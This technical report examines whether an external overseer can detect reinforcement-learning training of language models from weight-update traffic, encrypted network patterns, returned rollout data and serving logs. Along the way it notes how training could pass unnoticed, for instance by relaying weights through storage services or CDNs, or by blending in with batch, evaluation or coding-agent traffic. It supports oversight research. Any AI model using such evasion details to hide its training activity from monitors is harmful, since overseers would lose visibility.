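Weights usually pass through an intermediary when they move between sites. In the *AReaL-DTE* (2026) tests, every method used storage when the trainer and workers were in different clusters, because the two groups of chips had no direct channel. INTELLECT-2's relay servers worked much like a content delivery network, which distributes videos and software updates. The trainer cut each version into pieces, and workers could start downloading the first pieces before the last ones had reached the relay. The 14-minute broadcast ran at about 590 megabits per second. A training step took about 22 minutes, so weights were being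 transferred for well over half the time.

Object storage is a simpler intermediary. The trainer uploads a file and the workers download it. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* describes a trainer that uploads new weights as soon as an optimizer step finishes and inference servers that download them on their own schedule. Baseten, which hosts models for customers, describes a similar arrangement in which each rollout cluster finds and downloads new versions itself. The workers don't have to contact the trainer for weights, and someone watching their connection would see downloads from a storage service that many unrelated businesses may also use.

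Local copying reduces the traffic between sites further. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, a trainer in one data centre and eight rollout chips in another. When every chip fetched the weights over the long-distance link, each waited 7.8 seconds. When one pair of chips fetched them and passed them on locally, only that pair waited, for 2.5 seconds of a 60-second training step. Receiving the transfer into a staging copy in the background cut the wait to 0.21 seconds. AuroraRL likewise sends each version once per region, to a worker that forwards it to its neighbours. A network tap at the edge of the site would record a single delivery of each version, however many workers were inside.

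### The volume of a full copy and of a sparse update

A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 64 GB. If a worker receives a full copy every ten minutes, its incoming traffic averages

64 GB / 600 s ≈ 107 MB/s

At the speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcast, each copy would take over 14 minutes to arrive, so a ten-minute rhythm would be impossible. This is the problem that sparse weight updates solve. A sparse weight update is a message holding only the weights that changed since the last version. If 1% of the weights change, and each needs about six bytes for its new value and its position, the message contains

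320 million × 6 bytes ≈ 1.9 GB

and the average falls to 3.2 MB/s, a reduction of about 33 times.

Better encoding reduces the traffic further. Ruan and colleagues first stored the position of each changed weight as a full number, and an update for an 8-billion-parameter model took 414 MB. Changed weights are scattered through the model, so the gap between one and the next is usually small enough to fit in one byte. Storing the gaps instead of the positions cut the update to 202 MB, compared with 15.6 GB for the whole model. *SparseRL-Sync* reports updates 32 to 54 times smaller than a full copy before general-purpose compression and about 60 to 101 times smaller after it. At those ratios, the 32-billion-parameter worker would receive between 1.1 and 1.8 MB/s.

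Even this is more data than an eight-chip server could process if it received only text prompts. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so 3.2 MB/s of prompts would amount to 800,000 tokens a second. Reading a token with this model takes about 64 billion operations, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second could read at most about 15,600 tokens a second, and eight such chips about 125,000. A service that accepts images, video or large documents could easily receive 3.2 MB/s.

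### Why so few stored weights change

A training step leaves 99% of a model's weights unchanged because most of the updates are so small that rounding removes them. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights do receive a non-zero gradient at each step.

Workers usually hold their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with roughly two to three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, for example, neighbouring BF16 values are 1/128 apart. A change to a weight w alters its stored value only if it is larger than about |w|/256. Adam, the standard optimizer, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate η, regardless of the gradient's size. One step is therefore likely to alter the stored value only if

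|w| < 256 η

A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, so one typical step is too small to change the stored value of a weight larger than about 0.00077. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95–98% of the weights were larger than that. A weight of 0.01 would need to move by about 0.00004, or 13 typical steps in the same direction. The trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which these small changes add up, so the stored values do eventually change, but at different steps for different weights.

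Miahi and Belilovsky compared the BF16 values of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters over 400 training steps. On average, about 99% of the values stayed identical from one step to the next, and the share never fell below 98%. Even versions eight steps apart shared more than 98% of their values. Ruan and colleagues found that 1.1% of the values changed in a 4-billion-parameter model, 2.6% in Llama3-8B and 1.9% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The changes were spread over nearly all parts of the model, and the proportion was almost the same for three reinforcement learning algorithms.

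The sparsity depends on the learning rate and the number format. A higher learning rate would change more weights, but rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests. They also cite work in which the sparsity disappeared when both storage and computation used 32-bit numbers. Formats coarser than BF16 should increase it. In Baseten's test data for the large open model GLM-5.3, about 0.09% of the stored values differed between two successive versions, and 717 GiB of difference data, most of it zeros, compressed to 1.55 GiB.

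PULSE (Miahi and Belilovsky's method) and AuroraRL both send sparse updates that leave the worker with exactly the weights it would have received in a full copy. PULSE sends the new values themselves, and AuroraRL sends the differences to add to the old ones. Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSE in live training runs over the public internet, with a 7-billion-parameter model and volunteers' machines as rollout workers. Updates went out through object storage about every six minutes and averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full copy. Every update passed a check that the worker had rebuilt the trainer's weights exactly.

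Rollout workers still receive some full copies of the weights. *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a post by Fireworks, which sells inference, gives the example of a 1,024 GiB model whose successive versions differed by 20.3 GiB on average. Over 50 steps, the company's method reduced traffic by about 94%. That figure is consistent with two full copies and 48 small updates, in which case the full copies would account for two thirds of the remaining traffic. The Fireworks documentation recommends a full copy at the first step and another every 20 to 30 steps, partly so that a worker can recover quickly from a damaged update. A worker on this schedule would receive a long series of small files with a very large one at regular intervals.

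### Adapters make the updates smaller still

When a run trains only a LoRA adapter, the worker needs the full model once, and each later delivery contains just the adapter. *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) describes training an adapter for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. The adapter was 139.5 MB, about 4% of the model's size, but the trainer released a new version roughly every 15 seconds, so the traffic still averaged about 9 MB/s per worker.

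Sparse encoding helps little here. In a second task, about 61% of the adapter's stored values changed with each update, and sending only those values saved 16%. This fits the rounding explanation, since Li and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003, a hundred times higher than in Miahi and Belilovsky's main tests. The size below which a weight visibly changes would therefore also be a hundred times larger.

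To avoid sending a large adapter to each worker, Li and colleagues have the trainer send a compressed version of the adapter's gradient. Each worker uses it to perform the same optimizer update as the trainer. This cut each delivery from 139.5 MB to 2.3 MB. The model solved 81.6% of held-out puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2% when the trainer sent the whole adapter. In these tests, feedback from a larger model provided all or part of the training signal, and they have not yet tested the method with rewards alone.

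In this design the rollout workers apply weight updates, which usually only the trainer does, although they still run no backward pass. A detector that looks for optimizer updates might in principle pick these up. But each update covers only about 70 million adapter values, so any dip in power would probably be far shorter than the dip from updating a whole model.

The table gives the average incoming traffic per worker based on the reported sizes and intervals, assuming that every worker downloads every version itself.

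| System | Size of model | Sent per delivery | Interval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar and colleagues) | 32 billion parameters | 62 GB | about 22 minutes | 47 MB/s |
| AuroraRL (Ruan and colleagues) | 8 billion | 202 MB | about 1 minute | 3.3 MB/s |
| PULSE, live run (Miahi and Belilovsky) | 7 billion | 108 MB | about 6 minutes | 0.3 MB/s |
| Whole adapter (Li and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 139.5 MB | about 15 seconds | 9 MB/s |
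| Compressed adapter gradient (Li and colleagues) | 1.7 billion | 2.3 MB | about 16 seconds | 0.1 MB/s |

### Ordinary reasons for a server to load weights

Commercial servers load weights too. A provider starts extra servers when demand rises, and each new one needs a copy of the model. A provider that offers more models than fit in memory has to swap them in and out. Some services keep one base model loaded and switch adapters for each customer's requests. Providers also eventually release a new version and install it on all their servers.

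Little is known outside the companies concerned about how often these things happen. Ruan and colleagues give a figure only for spot servers, which cloud providers rent out cheaply but can take back at any time. A spot server typically lasts only a few hours, so a service that relies on them must keep loading its model onto replacements.

Average traffic is a poor way to tell rollout workers from commercial servers, as even this rough figure shows. If a provider replaced a server every three hours and downloaded a 64 GB model each time, the replacements would receive 5.9 MB/s on average, nearly twice as much as a rollout worker that gets a 1.9 GB sparse update every ten minutes. The number of deliveries separates the two better, since the commercial server would have eight a day and the rollout worker 144. At the intervals in the table, AuroraRL would make about 1,400 deliveries a day, PULSE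 240 and INTELLECT-2 about 65.

A service that swaps models might load weights just as often, but it chooses from a fixed collection, so it can keep copies on a local disk and reload them without traffic from outside. INTELLECT-2's workers similarly stored weights so that a restart would not trigger another download. A new version of the policy still has to come from outside, because the worker has never had it before.

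Loading customers' adapters is harder to distinguish from training. The files are small, a busy service may load them often, and many will be new to the server. A rollout worker that receives a complete adapter every 15 seconds could look much like a server loading adapters for many customers, at least to someone who can't read the files.

The software on a server does little to distinguish rollout generation from ordinary serving. *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a built-in vLLM feature for transferring weights in reinforcement learning. Commercial services also use vLLM, so finding this feature on a server would show only that the server could receive new weights.

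The same server may generate rollouts and serve ordinary inference requests. Fireworks offers to run customers' rollouts on its ordinary inference software and to install sparse weight updates in under a minute. It says its reinforcement learning work for Cursor reused production inference capacity for rollouts. Frequent new weights at such a site would be good evidence of training, but not of how much of the site's computing went into it.

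### What remains visible through encryption

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its timing or approximate size, so an observer can still notice transfers that recur regularly. PULSE's updates, for example, stayed close to 108 MB throughout the run, so an observer would have seen downloads of nearly the same size every few minutes. Larger full copies of the weights at fixed intervals would make the pattern more distinctive.

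But the observer would not know that the files contained weights. Databases and backup systems also send a full copy followed by small regular updates, and an AI service might refresh an index of documents in the same way. Regular deliveries are therefore a reason to ask the operator what the files are, and an operator running an ordinary service should be able to show this.

An observer can also notice many machines downloading the same amount of data from one source at about the same time. Encryption conceals whether the files are identical, but if the sizes and times match, they probably are. A commercial provider produces this pattern when it releases a model or starts many servers for the morning peak, whereas training repeats it with every new version of the weights. But if one worker receives the weights and copies them to the others, only a tap inside the site would show how many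 machines received them. If the weights come through a storage service, its access records would show which machines downloaded each file.

The most informative feature is how little successive versions differ, and detecting it requires access to the files or to the weights in the server's memory. If an inspector compared two full copies value by value and found that 98–99% of the values were identical, with the rest scattered through almost every part of the model, that would strongly suggest that one was a slightly trained version of the other. Pretraining uses learning rates about a hundred times higher, so each step changes far more of the stored values.

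An overseer who had recorded only each file's checksum could tell that a worker kept receiving new files, but not that the files were nearly the same. A checksum is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. INTELLECT-2's workers checked each download against a SHA-256 checksum. Sparse updates are easier to recognise once someone can open them. AuroraRL's updates, for instance, contain positions, the difference to add at each one and a label for the version they modify.

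A provider could produce one such difference by training its model a little further and releasing the result. A chain of hundreds of slightly different versions, arriving minutes apart, would be very hard to explain without a training run. But the machine receiving them could be a test server rather than a rollout worker, because developers often test a model during training, and a server that tested every version would receive the same files.

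## Rollouts sent back, as seen from the network

A test server and a rollout worker may download the same series of weights, but only the worker has to send rollouts to the trainer. This outgoing traffic is usually tiny compared with the weights, and encryption hides its contents. An outside observer has to judge whether it carries rollouts from the size and timing of the transfers and the machines at each end.

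### What a worker returns

The core of a returned rollout is a list of token identifiers, the numbers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary. The trainer needs them because it has to adjust the probabilities of the tokens the policy actually chose, and the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. *T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a computer terminal. A check of 1,402 samples from that run found no mismatches among the tokens used for learning.

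Many systems also return the probability the policy gave each token. At four bytes each, the token's identifier and probability take 8 bytes. The rest of the data is mostly small: the score, any tool results, a mask separating the tokens the model wrote from those it only read, and the version of the policy. In Ruan and colleagues' system, the trainer accepts a rollout only if its version number and checksum match the job it was issued for.

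Open networks need a fingerprint as well, since a volunteer could save money by running a smaller model. INTELLECT-2's workers computed one from the model's internal activations every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1%. A validator then recomputed the activations with the correct weights and compared them. In the volunteer network where Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSE, the fingerprint takes 4 bytes per token, which would bring the total to 12 bytes.

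Mixture-of-experts models can require far more. In each layer, such a model sends a token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. As *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains, small numerical differences can make the trainer pick a different expert from the one the worker used, which corrupts the gradient. Some systems therefore record the worker's choices and have the trainer reuse them. In *T1*, the record covers 48 layers with 8 experts each and uses 4 bytes per choice:

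48 × 8 × 4 = 1,536 bytes per token

For a rollout of 33,000 tokens, that is about 50 MB. An expert's number would normally fit in one or two bytes, so a more compact record could be a quarter or half the size.

Anyone who could open these files would have good evidence of training. Chat users have no use for a record of expert choices, and the version labels would reveal how often the policy changed. Scores alone would be weaker evidence, because developers also score the answers of finished models.

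### Bytes out and bytes in

A worker that generates 2,000 tokens a second and returns 8 bytes per token sends 16 KB/s, or 9.6 MB in ten minutes.

A commercial service that streams the same tokens to users sends much more data. Many services send each piece of text in a separate message as soon as the model produces it, so a token of about four bytes travels with labels, network addresses and encryption data. If each message takes 200 bytes, a plausible round number, the service sends 400 KB/s, or 240 MB in ten minutes, which is 25 times as much as the rollout worker sends. The difference comes from streaming, since the same tokens would take only 4.8 MB, half as much as the rollouts, if the service returned finished answers as plain text.

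The imbalance between incoming and outgoing data looks more distinctive. If the worker receives a full 64 GB copy of the weights every ten minutes, it receives about 6,700 bytes for every byte it sends. With 1.9 GB sparse updates, the ratio is about 200 to 1. The table repeats this calculation for other cases, with only weights counted as incoming data and a rate of 2,000 tokens a second. The AuroraRL row instead uses 2,500, which Ruan and colleagues give as an example for an older chip.

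| Case | Received | Sent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model, full copy every ten minutes | 64 GB | 9.6 MB | 6,700 to 1 |
| Same model, sparse updates | 1.9 GB | 9.6 MB | 200 to 1 |
| AuroraRL, 8 billion parameters, one minute | 202 MB | 1.2 MB | 170 to 1 |
| PULSE live run, six minutes, 12 bytes per token | 108 MB | 8.6 MB | 12.5 to 1 |
| 122-billion-parameter model, sparse updates, expert choices returned | 7.3 GB | 1.85 GB | 4 to 1 |
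| Site with 100 workers sharing each 1.9 GB update | 1.9 GB | 960 MB | 2 to 1 |

The 7.3 GB figure assumes that 1% of the weights change and that each changed weight takes six bytes, as in the earlier example of a sparse update.

The last row is the most discouraging for an overseer, because the imbalance shrinks as a site grows, and a large site matters more than a single machine. It shrinks because the workers share one download but each sends its own rollouts. With full copies, the 100-worker site would still have a ratio of 67 to 1.

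A chat server that has been running for a while shows the opposite imbalance. A 2,000-token prompt is about 8 KB of text, while a 500-token answer streamed at 200 bytes per token is 100 KB. A high ratio therefore does help to rule out ordinary chat, but several other workloads produce one:

- A server that captions photographs might receive a 1 MB image and return 400 bytes of text, a ratio of 2,500 to 1.
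- A batch inference server on a spot machine, replaced every three hours, would download a 64 GB model each time and return about 86 MB of plain text at 2,000 tokens a second. That is a ratio of about 740 to 1.
- A chat server on the same replacement schedule would stream about 4.3 GB in three hours, so its ratio would be about 15 to 1, slightly above the PULSE figure.

Video analysis, speech transcription and document classification also take in a lot of data and return little. As with average traffic, the number of deliveries would be more informative than the ratio.

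### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption leaves the addresses, direction, timing and approximate size of each packet visible. When a service streams its answers, these can reveal a lot because, as *NetEcho* (2025) explains, the model produces tokens at fairly steady intervals and a packet's length depends on the length of the text inside. If a packet holds several tokens, an observer learns only their combined length.

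Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much an observer could infer from encrypted traffic. They ran ten open language models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. A random forest that saw only packet times, sizes and directions identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Using only the response packets, it also identified which of six kinds of task a prompt belonged to with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

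These figures come from favourable conditions. The classifier was trained on examples from every model it might encounter, and the researchers assumed that an observer could tell where each exchange began and ended. Accuracy fell to 92% with twenty candidate models. In a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that major commercial providers already group tokens and pad their messages to protect users. These measures don't remove the leak entirely, since *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports inferring prompt topics even from providers that group tokens.

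An observer who can identify a model through encryption may be unable to identify a rollout worker, because most of the information that identified models came from the way the server streamed its answers. In a test with one recording per model and prompt, Pouryousef and colleagues achieved 94.2% accuracy using only the size, length and spacing of bursts of packets, compared with 30.2% using only the total volume and direction of traffic. A rollout worker that uploads finished rollouts as files produces none of the streaming patterns, which leaves the observer mainly with volume and direction, the least useful kind of information in this test.

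Nobody appears to have tested whether traffic can be used to detect the changes between successive versions of a policy during training. The classifier did distinguish two of the models that shared the same 14-billion-parameter base and differed only in later training, recognising 100% of one model's exchanges and 96.7% of the other's. But a whole programme of additional training separated those two models, whereas successive versions of a policy may differ by only a few minutes of training.

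Rollouts that use tools may expose more if the tools run somewhere else, because each turn then crosses the network as a request and a response, much as it does when a customer's software agent calls a commercial model. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together on tasks such as coding, research or bargaining. A classifier identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. An observer might therefore recognise a coding agent, but this wouldn't distinguish rollouts from ordinary serving, since many paying customers run coding agents too.

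### Recognising training from its traffic

No published study appears to have tested whether network traffic can be used to distinguish rollout workers from commercial servers. The closest studies identify other kinds of training, on networks where the researchers already knew training was happening.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used records from the switches inside a cloud provider's training platform. Each record gives the source, destination, size, start time and duration of a transfer. The program puts two GPUs in the same group if they exchange data, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the platform's users confirmed them. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it also correctly identified which connections carried gradients and which carried partial results between layers.

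This is impressive for an observer who can't see the customers' software, but the program only had to separate training jobs from each other. A commercial model split across several servers would also form a group of GPUs that exchange data. Rollout workers might appear as many small groups, or not at all where the model fits on one server, because traffic inside a server doesn't pass through a switch. If the trainer sent weights directly to the workers' chips, those transfers should join all the workers into one group, which would expose the structure of the run. If the weights went through storage, there would be no direct transfers to link the workers.

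The other studies concern federated learning, in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and return the changes to a central server. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from such devices for about five minutes at a time and used it to infer which of two families of small neural network a device was training. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was over 98% when only those families were present and up to 91% when others might be. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar approach.

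Neither transfers easily to rollouts. After each large download, a device in federated learning uploads an update roughly as large as the model, while a rollout worker returns text and a few numbers per token. In addition, the models Shuvo and colleagues tested processed images or sensor readings rather than language.

### Who connects to whom

The pattern of connections may be more useful than the size of the transfers. A public service receives connections from a large and changing set of users, most of whom send short requests. An INTELLECT-2 worker opened its own connections to a small, fixed set of machines. It repeatedly checked a counter to see which training step still needed rollouts, regularly signalled that it was running, downloaded weights from the relay servers and uploaded its results. The relay servers accepted connections only from known participants. Large files went out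 from the centre to many workers, and small files came back.

A batch inference system can have the same traffic pattern. Its workers also request jobs from a coordinator, fetch inputs and upload results, and they don't need to accept public connections. The pattern separates rollout workers from a chat service that users reach directly, but gives little indication of whether a coordinator is running a training loop or working through a queue of documents.

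Rollout generation is harder to tell apart from a chat service by its network traffic when the chat service uses a gateway. A provider with many servers usually has users connect to a gateway, which forwards each request to a server with room for it. Each server then exchanges traffic with only one or two internal machines, however many users there are. *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's account of its training software, describes the same arrangement. A router gives each new task to the rollout engine with the fewest active requests, then sends every later turn of that task to the same engine so that the engine can reuse its KV cache. To tell the two systems apart, an observer would have to look past the gateway or router to the source of the requests.

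Rollout workers can also have many clients. According to Ruan and colleagues, the training of Cursor's Composer 2 involved hundreds of thousands of simulated working environments. Each environment acts somewhat like a customer's machine, sending the model its latest results and waiting for the next action. If the environments connected directly to the workers, an observer counting addresses could mistake the workers for a busy commercial service.

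Content delivery networks and storage services hide the endpoints further. INTELLECT-2 placed its coordination interfaces behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many unrelated websites, so someone watching a worker's connection would have seen a Cloudflare address. The PULSE network passed both rollouts and weights through object storage, so the trainer and the workers never had to contact each other. Someone watching one worker would have seen only regular downloads from a storage provider and smaller uploads to it.

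### What each network observer can see

An internet provider sees the traffic between a site and the outside world. At a volunteer's home, this traffic could be quite revealing if the worker downloads full copies of the weights. A worker that downloaded every version in INTELLECT-2 would have received about 4 TB a day. With updates as large and frequent as those in PULSE, it would receive about 26 GB a day, comparable to several hours of high-quality video. For a data centre, the provider sees only the combined traffic of everything inside, and it can't tell which machine produced an upload if the centre's machines share an outside address.

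The operator of a data centre's internal network can see much more if its switches keep a record of each transfer. The operator could notice that every few minutes one machine receives a file from outside and then copies the same amount of data to a hundred others. But many operators have only byte counters. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of one AI cluster, found that these could not be attributed to individual jobs because they add up all the traffic passing through a switch. During one measurement, a separate six-machine job inflated the figures. The counters were also read once a minute, which would lump a weight transfer lasting a few seconds in with the rest of that minute's traffic. A tap installed by agreement could record more.

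A cloud host can separate traffic by virtual machine and knows which machines belong to the same customer. If it also runs the storage service, its access records can show that a group of machines wrote small files, and that another machine read them and then wrote a large file, which the whole group downloaded. The host could then link these seemingly unrelated transfers into one loop without opening any files. This works only if the host can see every part of the loop. In a set-up that Ruan and colleagues used to compare costs, the trainer's chips came from one company and the workers' chips from another, so neither company would have seen the whole loop from its own machines.

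## Request patterns, and customer traffic that also trains the model

Whoever runs the serving software can read each prompt, its settings, the answer, the account and the time, which encryption hides from the network. The operator might be a developer's own engineers or a company such as Fireworks that hosts models for others. Training requests look unusual in the operator's logs if they aren't disguised, but most of their unusual features also appear in ordinary traffic. Some companies also train their models on their customers' requests.

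### What a trainer asks for

The most distinctive feature is group sampling, because the same prompt arrives once for every answer in its group. Groups usually have 8 or 16 answers, but Chen and colleagues give 64 as an example for very hard tasks, such as writing low-level programs for GPUs. One of their runs used batches of 512 rollouts from only 32 problems. Requests may also carry labels. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (Hong, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each request reaches the router with an identifier for its rollout and another for its group, if it has one. Prompts can also return in later passes through the training data, and *Beat the long tail* (2025) reports that the new answers then reused much of the earlier wording.

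A trainer also needs more than the generated text. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for spreading requests over many inference servers, has functions to meet this need. NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning* page recommends Dynamo for rollouts when many workers face bursty traffic and share long prompts, and reports that Cognition used it while training its coding model SWE-1.7. The table lists functions from NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* and *Dynamo serving for vLLM generation*, along with plausible uses outside training.

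| Function | Use in training | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Send the prompt as token numbers | Keeps the worker's tokens identical to the trainer's | Programs that do their own tokenising |
| Return the probability of each token | Lets the trainer correct for staleness | Confidence scores, multiple-choice tests |
| Return the experts chosen for each token | Lets the trainer repeat the same choices | Debugging |
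| Pause, load weights, resume | Weight synchronisation | Installing a new release without a restart |
| Label the version of the weights | Lets the trainer reject stale rollouts | Keeping track of releases |

Requests for token probabilities are weak evidence, since commercial interfaces have offered them for years. Steady requests for expert choices would be much stronger evidence, though only some systems make them. The controls for pausing and relabelling are also informative. vLLM's *Async RL* page describes endpoints for them that work only when the operator starts the server in a development mode, which a public service would presumably have little reason to do.

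The timing of requests depends on whether the run is synchronous or asynchronous. In a synchronous run, a whole batch arrives at once and then dwindles. *RollPacker* (2025) describes tests with a 14-billion-parameter model in which three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. GPU utilisation peaked near 80% and then fell to zero on one chip after another as the short answers finished. In one of the runs by Chen and colleagues, a single slow rollout took 7,500 seconds, over two hours. An asynchronous run starts new rollouts as old ones finish, which keeps the load on its servers fairly constant.

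The number of requests also varies from one update to the next, because the trainer discards groups with uniform scores. *ARC* (2026) reports that the share of usable groups drifted down from 53% to 27% over 88 steps of a production run. At those rates, a system that needs 32 usable groups would have to start about 60 at the beginning of that period and about 119 at the end. In a run that Gao and colleagues measured, the number of rollouts in a step reached 5.7 times the requested batch size.

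When the tasks involve programming, each rollout also needs at least one sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model's code can run. Chen and colleagues tried between 96 and 960 simultaneous rollouts. At 960 they exceeded their account limits with the sandbox provider, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. Sandbox activity shows up in the serving software only as pauses while a tool runs. Hong and colleagues found that these pauses took up 7% of an agent's time with one model and 23% with another.

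A less obvious signal is that the model's behavior changes as it learns. During Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 training run, the average number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51, and the answers in each turn became about three times as long. A finished model that keeps receiving similar tasks should not drift like this. A change in the tasks customers send could have a similar effect, but someone who can read the prompts could check for that.

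### The same features in commercial traffic

Rollout generation can continue at the same rate overnight, whereas traffic to most inference services falls. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's model service and found that load peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform and found daily and weekly cycles throughout the year.

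But traffic without a daily cycle can still be ordinary customer traffic. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.48 billion requests on a marketplace with customers around the world and found no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests. How unevenly requests arrived within each five-minute window did follow a daily rhythm, so a finer measure might reveal human customers where the total does not, though it wouldn't help with services whose customers are mostly programs.

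Bursts are also common in customer traffic. Xiang and colleagues suspect that some come from programs that submit requests in batches, and they traced most of the irregularity in one workload to a few large clients. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, about half the repeat requests came within a tenth of a second of the same user's previous request to the same model. Training bursts differ mainly in scale. *RL in the Wild* (2025) reports that one training step often takes minutes and sometimes more than an hour, so an operator would have to look for waves of requests that last that long, each ending in a tail of slow answers.

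Serving software keeps the KV cache of recent prompts so that it can skip prefill for any opening it has already processed, and its statistics show how often this happens. A high rate of reuse can come from group sampling, but it can also come from ordinary requests that begin with the same text. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) describes a trace of business customers in which single requests, with no earlier conversation, accounted for 97% of the reuse, mainly because programs put the same instructions at the start of every request. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either almost nothing or almost everything.

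A better test would count requests whose whole prompt is identical. A customer-service program repeats its instructions but adds a different question each time, whereas all 16 requests in a rollout group start from the same text. Cache statistics don't show this difference clearly, but an operator who has the prompts can easily see it.

A private model with a single client is not suspicious in itself either. More than half of the 9,174 models on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied were private, and most models, including many busy ones, got the bulk of their traffic from relatively few users.

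Rollouts and ordinary requests differ most in length, at least for one type of rollout. Hong and colleagues recorded a training system that mixed three types: problems with automatically checkable answers, prompts scored according to human preferences, and agent tasks that require tools. For comparison, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work.

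| Requests | Median prompt (tokens) | Median answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with checkable answers (Hong and colleagues) | 156 | 47,583 |
| Rollouts scored on human preferences (Hong and colleagues) | 60 | 7,344 |
| Agent rollouts, each turn (Hong and colleagues) | 37,757 | 148 |
| Developers' coding agents, each turn (Zhu and colleagues) | about 120,000 | 214 |
| Commercial platform, early 2026 (Nixon and colleagues) | thousands | under 100 |

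A median answer of more than 47,000 tokens would stand out on any of the commercial services studied. At least one in twenty of these rollouts also ended within a few hundred tokens of the system's limit of about 131,000, which suggests that the limit cut them off. But agent rollouts, which were only 43% of the tasks in the mixture, made up 98% of the requests because each took about 70 turns. A typical request therefore had a long prompt and a short answer, much like the developers' traffic. These figures come from one company's training system, and its researchers point out that lengths depend on the model, the data and the tasks.

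### Batch jobs, evaluations, synthetic data and coding agents

Batch inference, like rollout generation, has a constant load and no users waiting. It usually needs only one answer per input, so group sampling distinguishes rollouts from it in simple cases such as classifying documents. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at Ant Group that sells both kinds of work and handles their interruptions differently. Batch customers queue their requests and check back later, so the system may pause or restart those requests. A trainer is waiting for the result of each rollout request, so the system moves interrupted rollout requests to another server instead. The platform can easily tell the two apart because customers choose the product by name. A customer who bought ordinary inference and used it for rollouts would be harder to identify.

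Model evaluation resembles rollout generation more closely. Developers evaluating a model often give it several attempts at each problem, score the attempts automatically and run code in sandboxes. Evaluation and training may even use the same problems. Chen and colleagues describe a run that trained on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems usually used as a test. The run used 8 attempts per problem and batches of 64 rollouts. One pass through the set would produce 4,000 attempts, the same number as an evaluation with 8 attempts per problem, but the trainer could update the model about 62 times during that pass.

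An evaluation of one finished model can therefore be recognized because its weights don't change and it ends. Developers also test successive versions during training, so the weights change there too. In that case the prompts should help, because a test has to give every version the same problems for the scores to be comparable, whereas training mostly works through new problems and returns to old ones only in a later pass. Some software also handles the two separately, for unrelated reasons. In NeMo RL, NVIDIA's training framework, rollouts return token IDs and probabilities, while evaluation uses a separate function that returns text.

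Synthetic data generation may be the hardest of the finished-model workloads to distinguish from rollout generation. A developer has a model write several answers to each prompt, scores them and keeps the best as training examples, often for a different model. Like rollout generation, this can involve groups of answers to the same prompt, long answers, a verifier and weeks at full load. Published traces of such jobs seem to be lacking, so any comparison has to rest on how the procedure works. The only dependable difference is that the generating model's weights stay fixed. If the developer then trains the same model on the selected answers and starts again, the procedure becomes a slow form of reinforcement learning, with perhaps days between model versions instead of minutes.

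Coding agents produce nearly the same stream of requests as agent rollouts: a growing history, a short reply, a tool call, then the same history with the result added. Reuse of earlier text is high in both. Zhu and colleagues measured 95.7% for coding agents, and Hong and colleagues measured 92–98% for rollouts with well-tuned routers. Pauses by users can distinguish only some coding-agent sessions from rollouts. Most of the reuse failures in TraceLab occurred when a person took so long to reply that the server had discarded the history. But at least half of the sessions consisted of a single user request, after which the agent worked alone, so they had no such pauses.

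Group sampling, in which a model attempts the same task several times, distinguishes a rollout from an agent that tries a task once. It doesn't distinguish rollouts from products that start several attempts at the same task and keep the best one, because those products also need identical starting points, sandboxes and often an automatic test. Developers may also deliberately design training to resemble the product. Cursor built its Cloud Agents, which work on a customer's code in a virtual machine, alongside the reinforcement learning system for its Composer model, according to an account of a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference for developers.

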